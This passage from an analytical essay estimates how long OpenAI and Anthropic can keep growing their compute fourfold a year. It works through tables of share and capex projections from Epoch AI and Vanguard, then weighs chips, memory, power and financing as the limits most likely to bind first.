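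| Year | The two developers' share at the start | Growth left for everyone else that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 27% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 36% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 63% | 1.3 times |

In the fifth year, Google, Meta, Chinese developers and all other users together could add only 30 percent. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and has its own models to train, so it would probably start refusing to sell long before then. The headroom is more likely to last three or four years than five.

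Epoch AI's growth rates are round numbers, and newer evidence lowers both. The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year instead of 3-fold. OpenAI's plans suggest that its capacity will also grow more slowly than Epoch AI's rate. If OpenAI goes from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 12 at the end of 2027, its power will grow 2.5-fold a year. With 40 percent more compute per watt each year, its capacity will grow 3.5-fold a year. If Anthropic grows at the same rate, the two companies' share of the world's stock will double in 2.3 years, which is close to the result from Epoch AI's original rates because both rates are lower.

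Once the headroom is gone, the leaders can grow 4-fold a year only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI says that capex would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Its own figures imply that capex would have to more than triple. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much compute takes 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times as much money. At that rate, capex would be $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, and the 2030 figure is nearly a quarter of today's world output. Even if chips improved twice as fast, by 60 percent a year, capex would have to grow 2.5-fold annually.

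Wall Street analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise in 2027 and then level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next four years. The table shows how that spending would change the world's stock of chips, starting from 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including 32 million added that year. The calculation assumes that each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year and that nobody scraps old chips.

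| End of year | Capex | H100-equivalents | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 111 million | 2.1 times |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 194 million | 1.8 times |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 294 million | 1.5 times |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 435 million | 1.5 times |

If spending stayed flat, the world's compute would still grow about eightfold in four years, but the leading AI companies would run out of room to increase their share much sooner. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 27 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would have half of it a year later and would need more than all of it by the end of 2028.

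Analysts' forecasts for later years deserve little trust, however. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Simple trends have done better so far. In February, Epoch AI projected first-quarter capex of $155.1 billion, and the companies spent $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have signaled larger increases in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four biggest spenders will probably reach a trillion dollars that year.

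### Which limit comes first

In late 2026, factory output and construction are limiting growth more than money is. Microsoft spent less than it planned because capacity arrived late, and Amazon says it has sold capacity it hasn't yet built. These limits delay orders but don't cancel them. A memory shortage can also reduce how many chips buyers want, because higher memory prices mean a given budget buys fewer chips. That effect would reverse when memory gets cheaper.

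In 2027, chips and memory will probably limit growth more than power does if the data centers now under construction open on time. Power will be the tighter limit if they open late. The supply of chips, memory and power depends on projects that companies have already started, so it should be growing more freely by 2028, just as the amount hyperscalers need from outside investors passes a trillion dollars a year.

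A shortage of money limits demand, and chipmakers would see the same drop in sales as if nobody wanted the chips. When that would happen depends on AI revenue. If revenue grows fast enough to lift cash flow by 40 or 50 percent a year, hyperscalers could keep increasing their spending well past 2028 without asking investors for more and more money. If revenue disappoints, lenders could stop the growth in 2027, before the new memory factories reach full output.

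The companies' own forecasts should show when money becomes the limit. That will have happened if Amazon or Alphabet plans flat capex for 2028 while its cloud is still sold out and chips are available.
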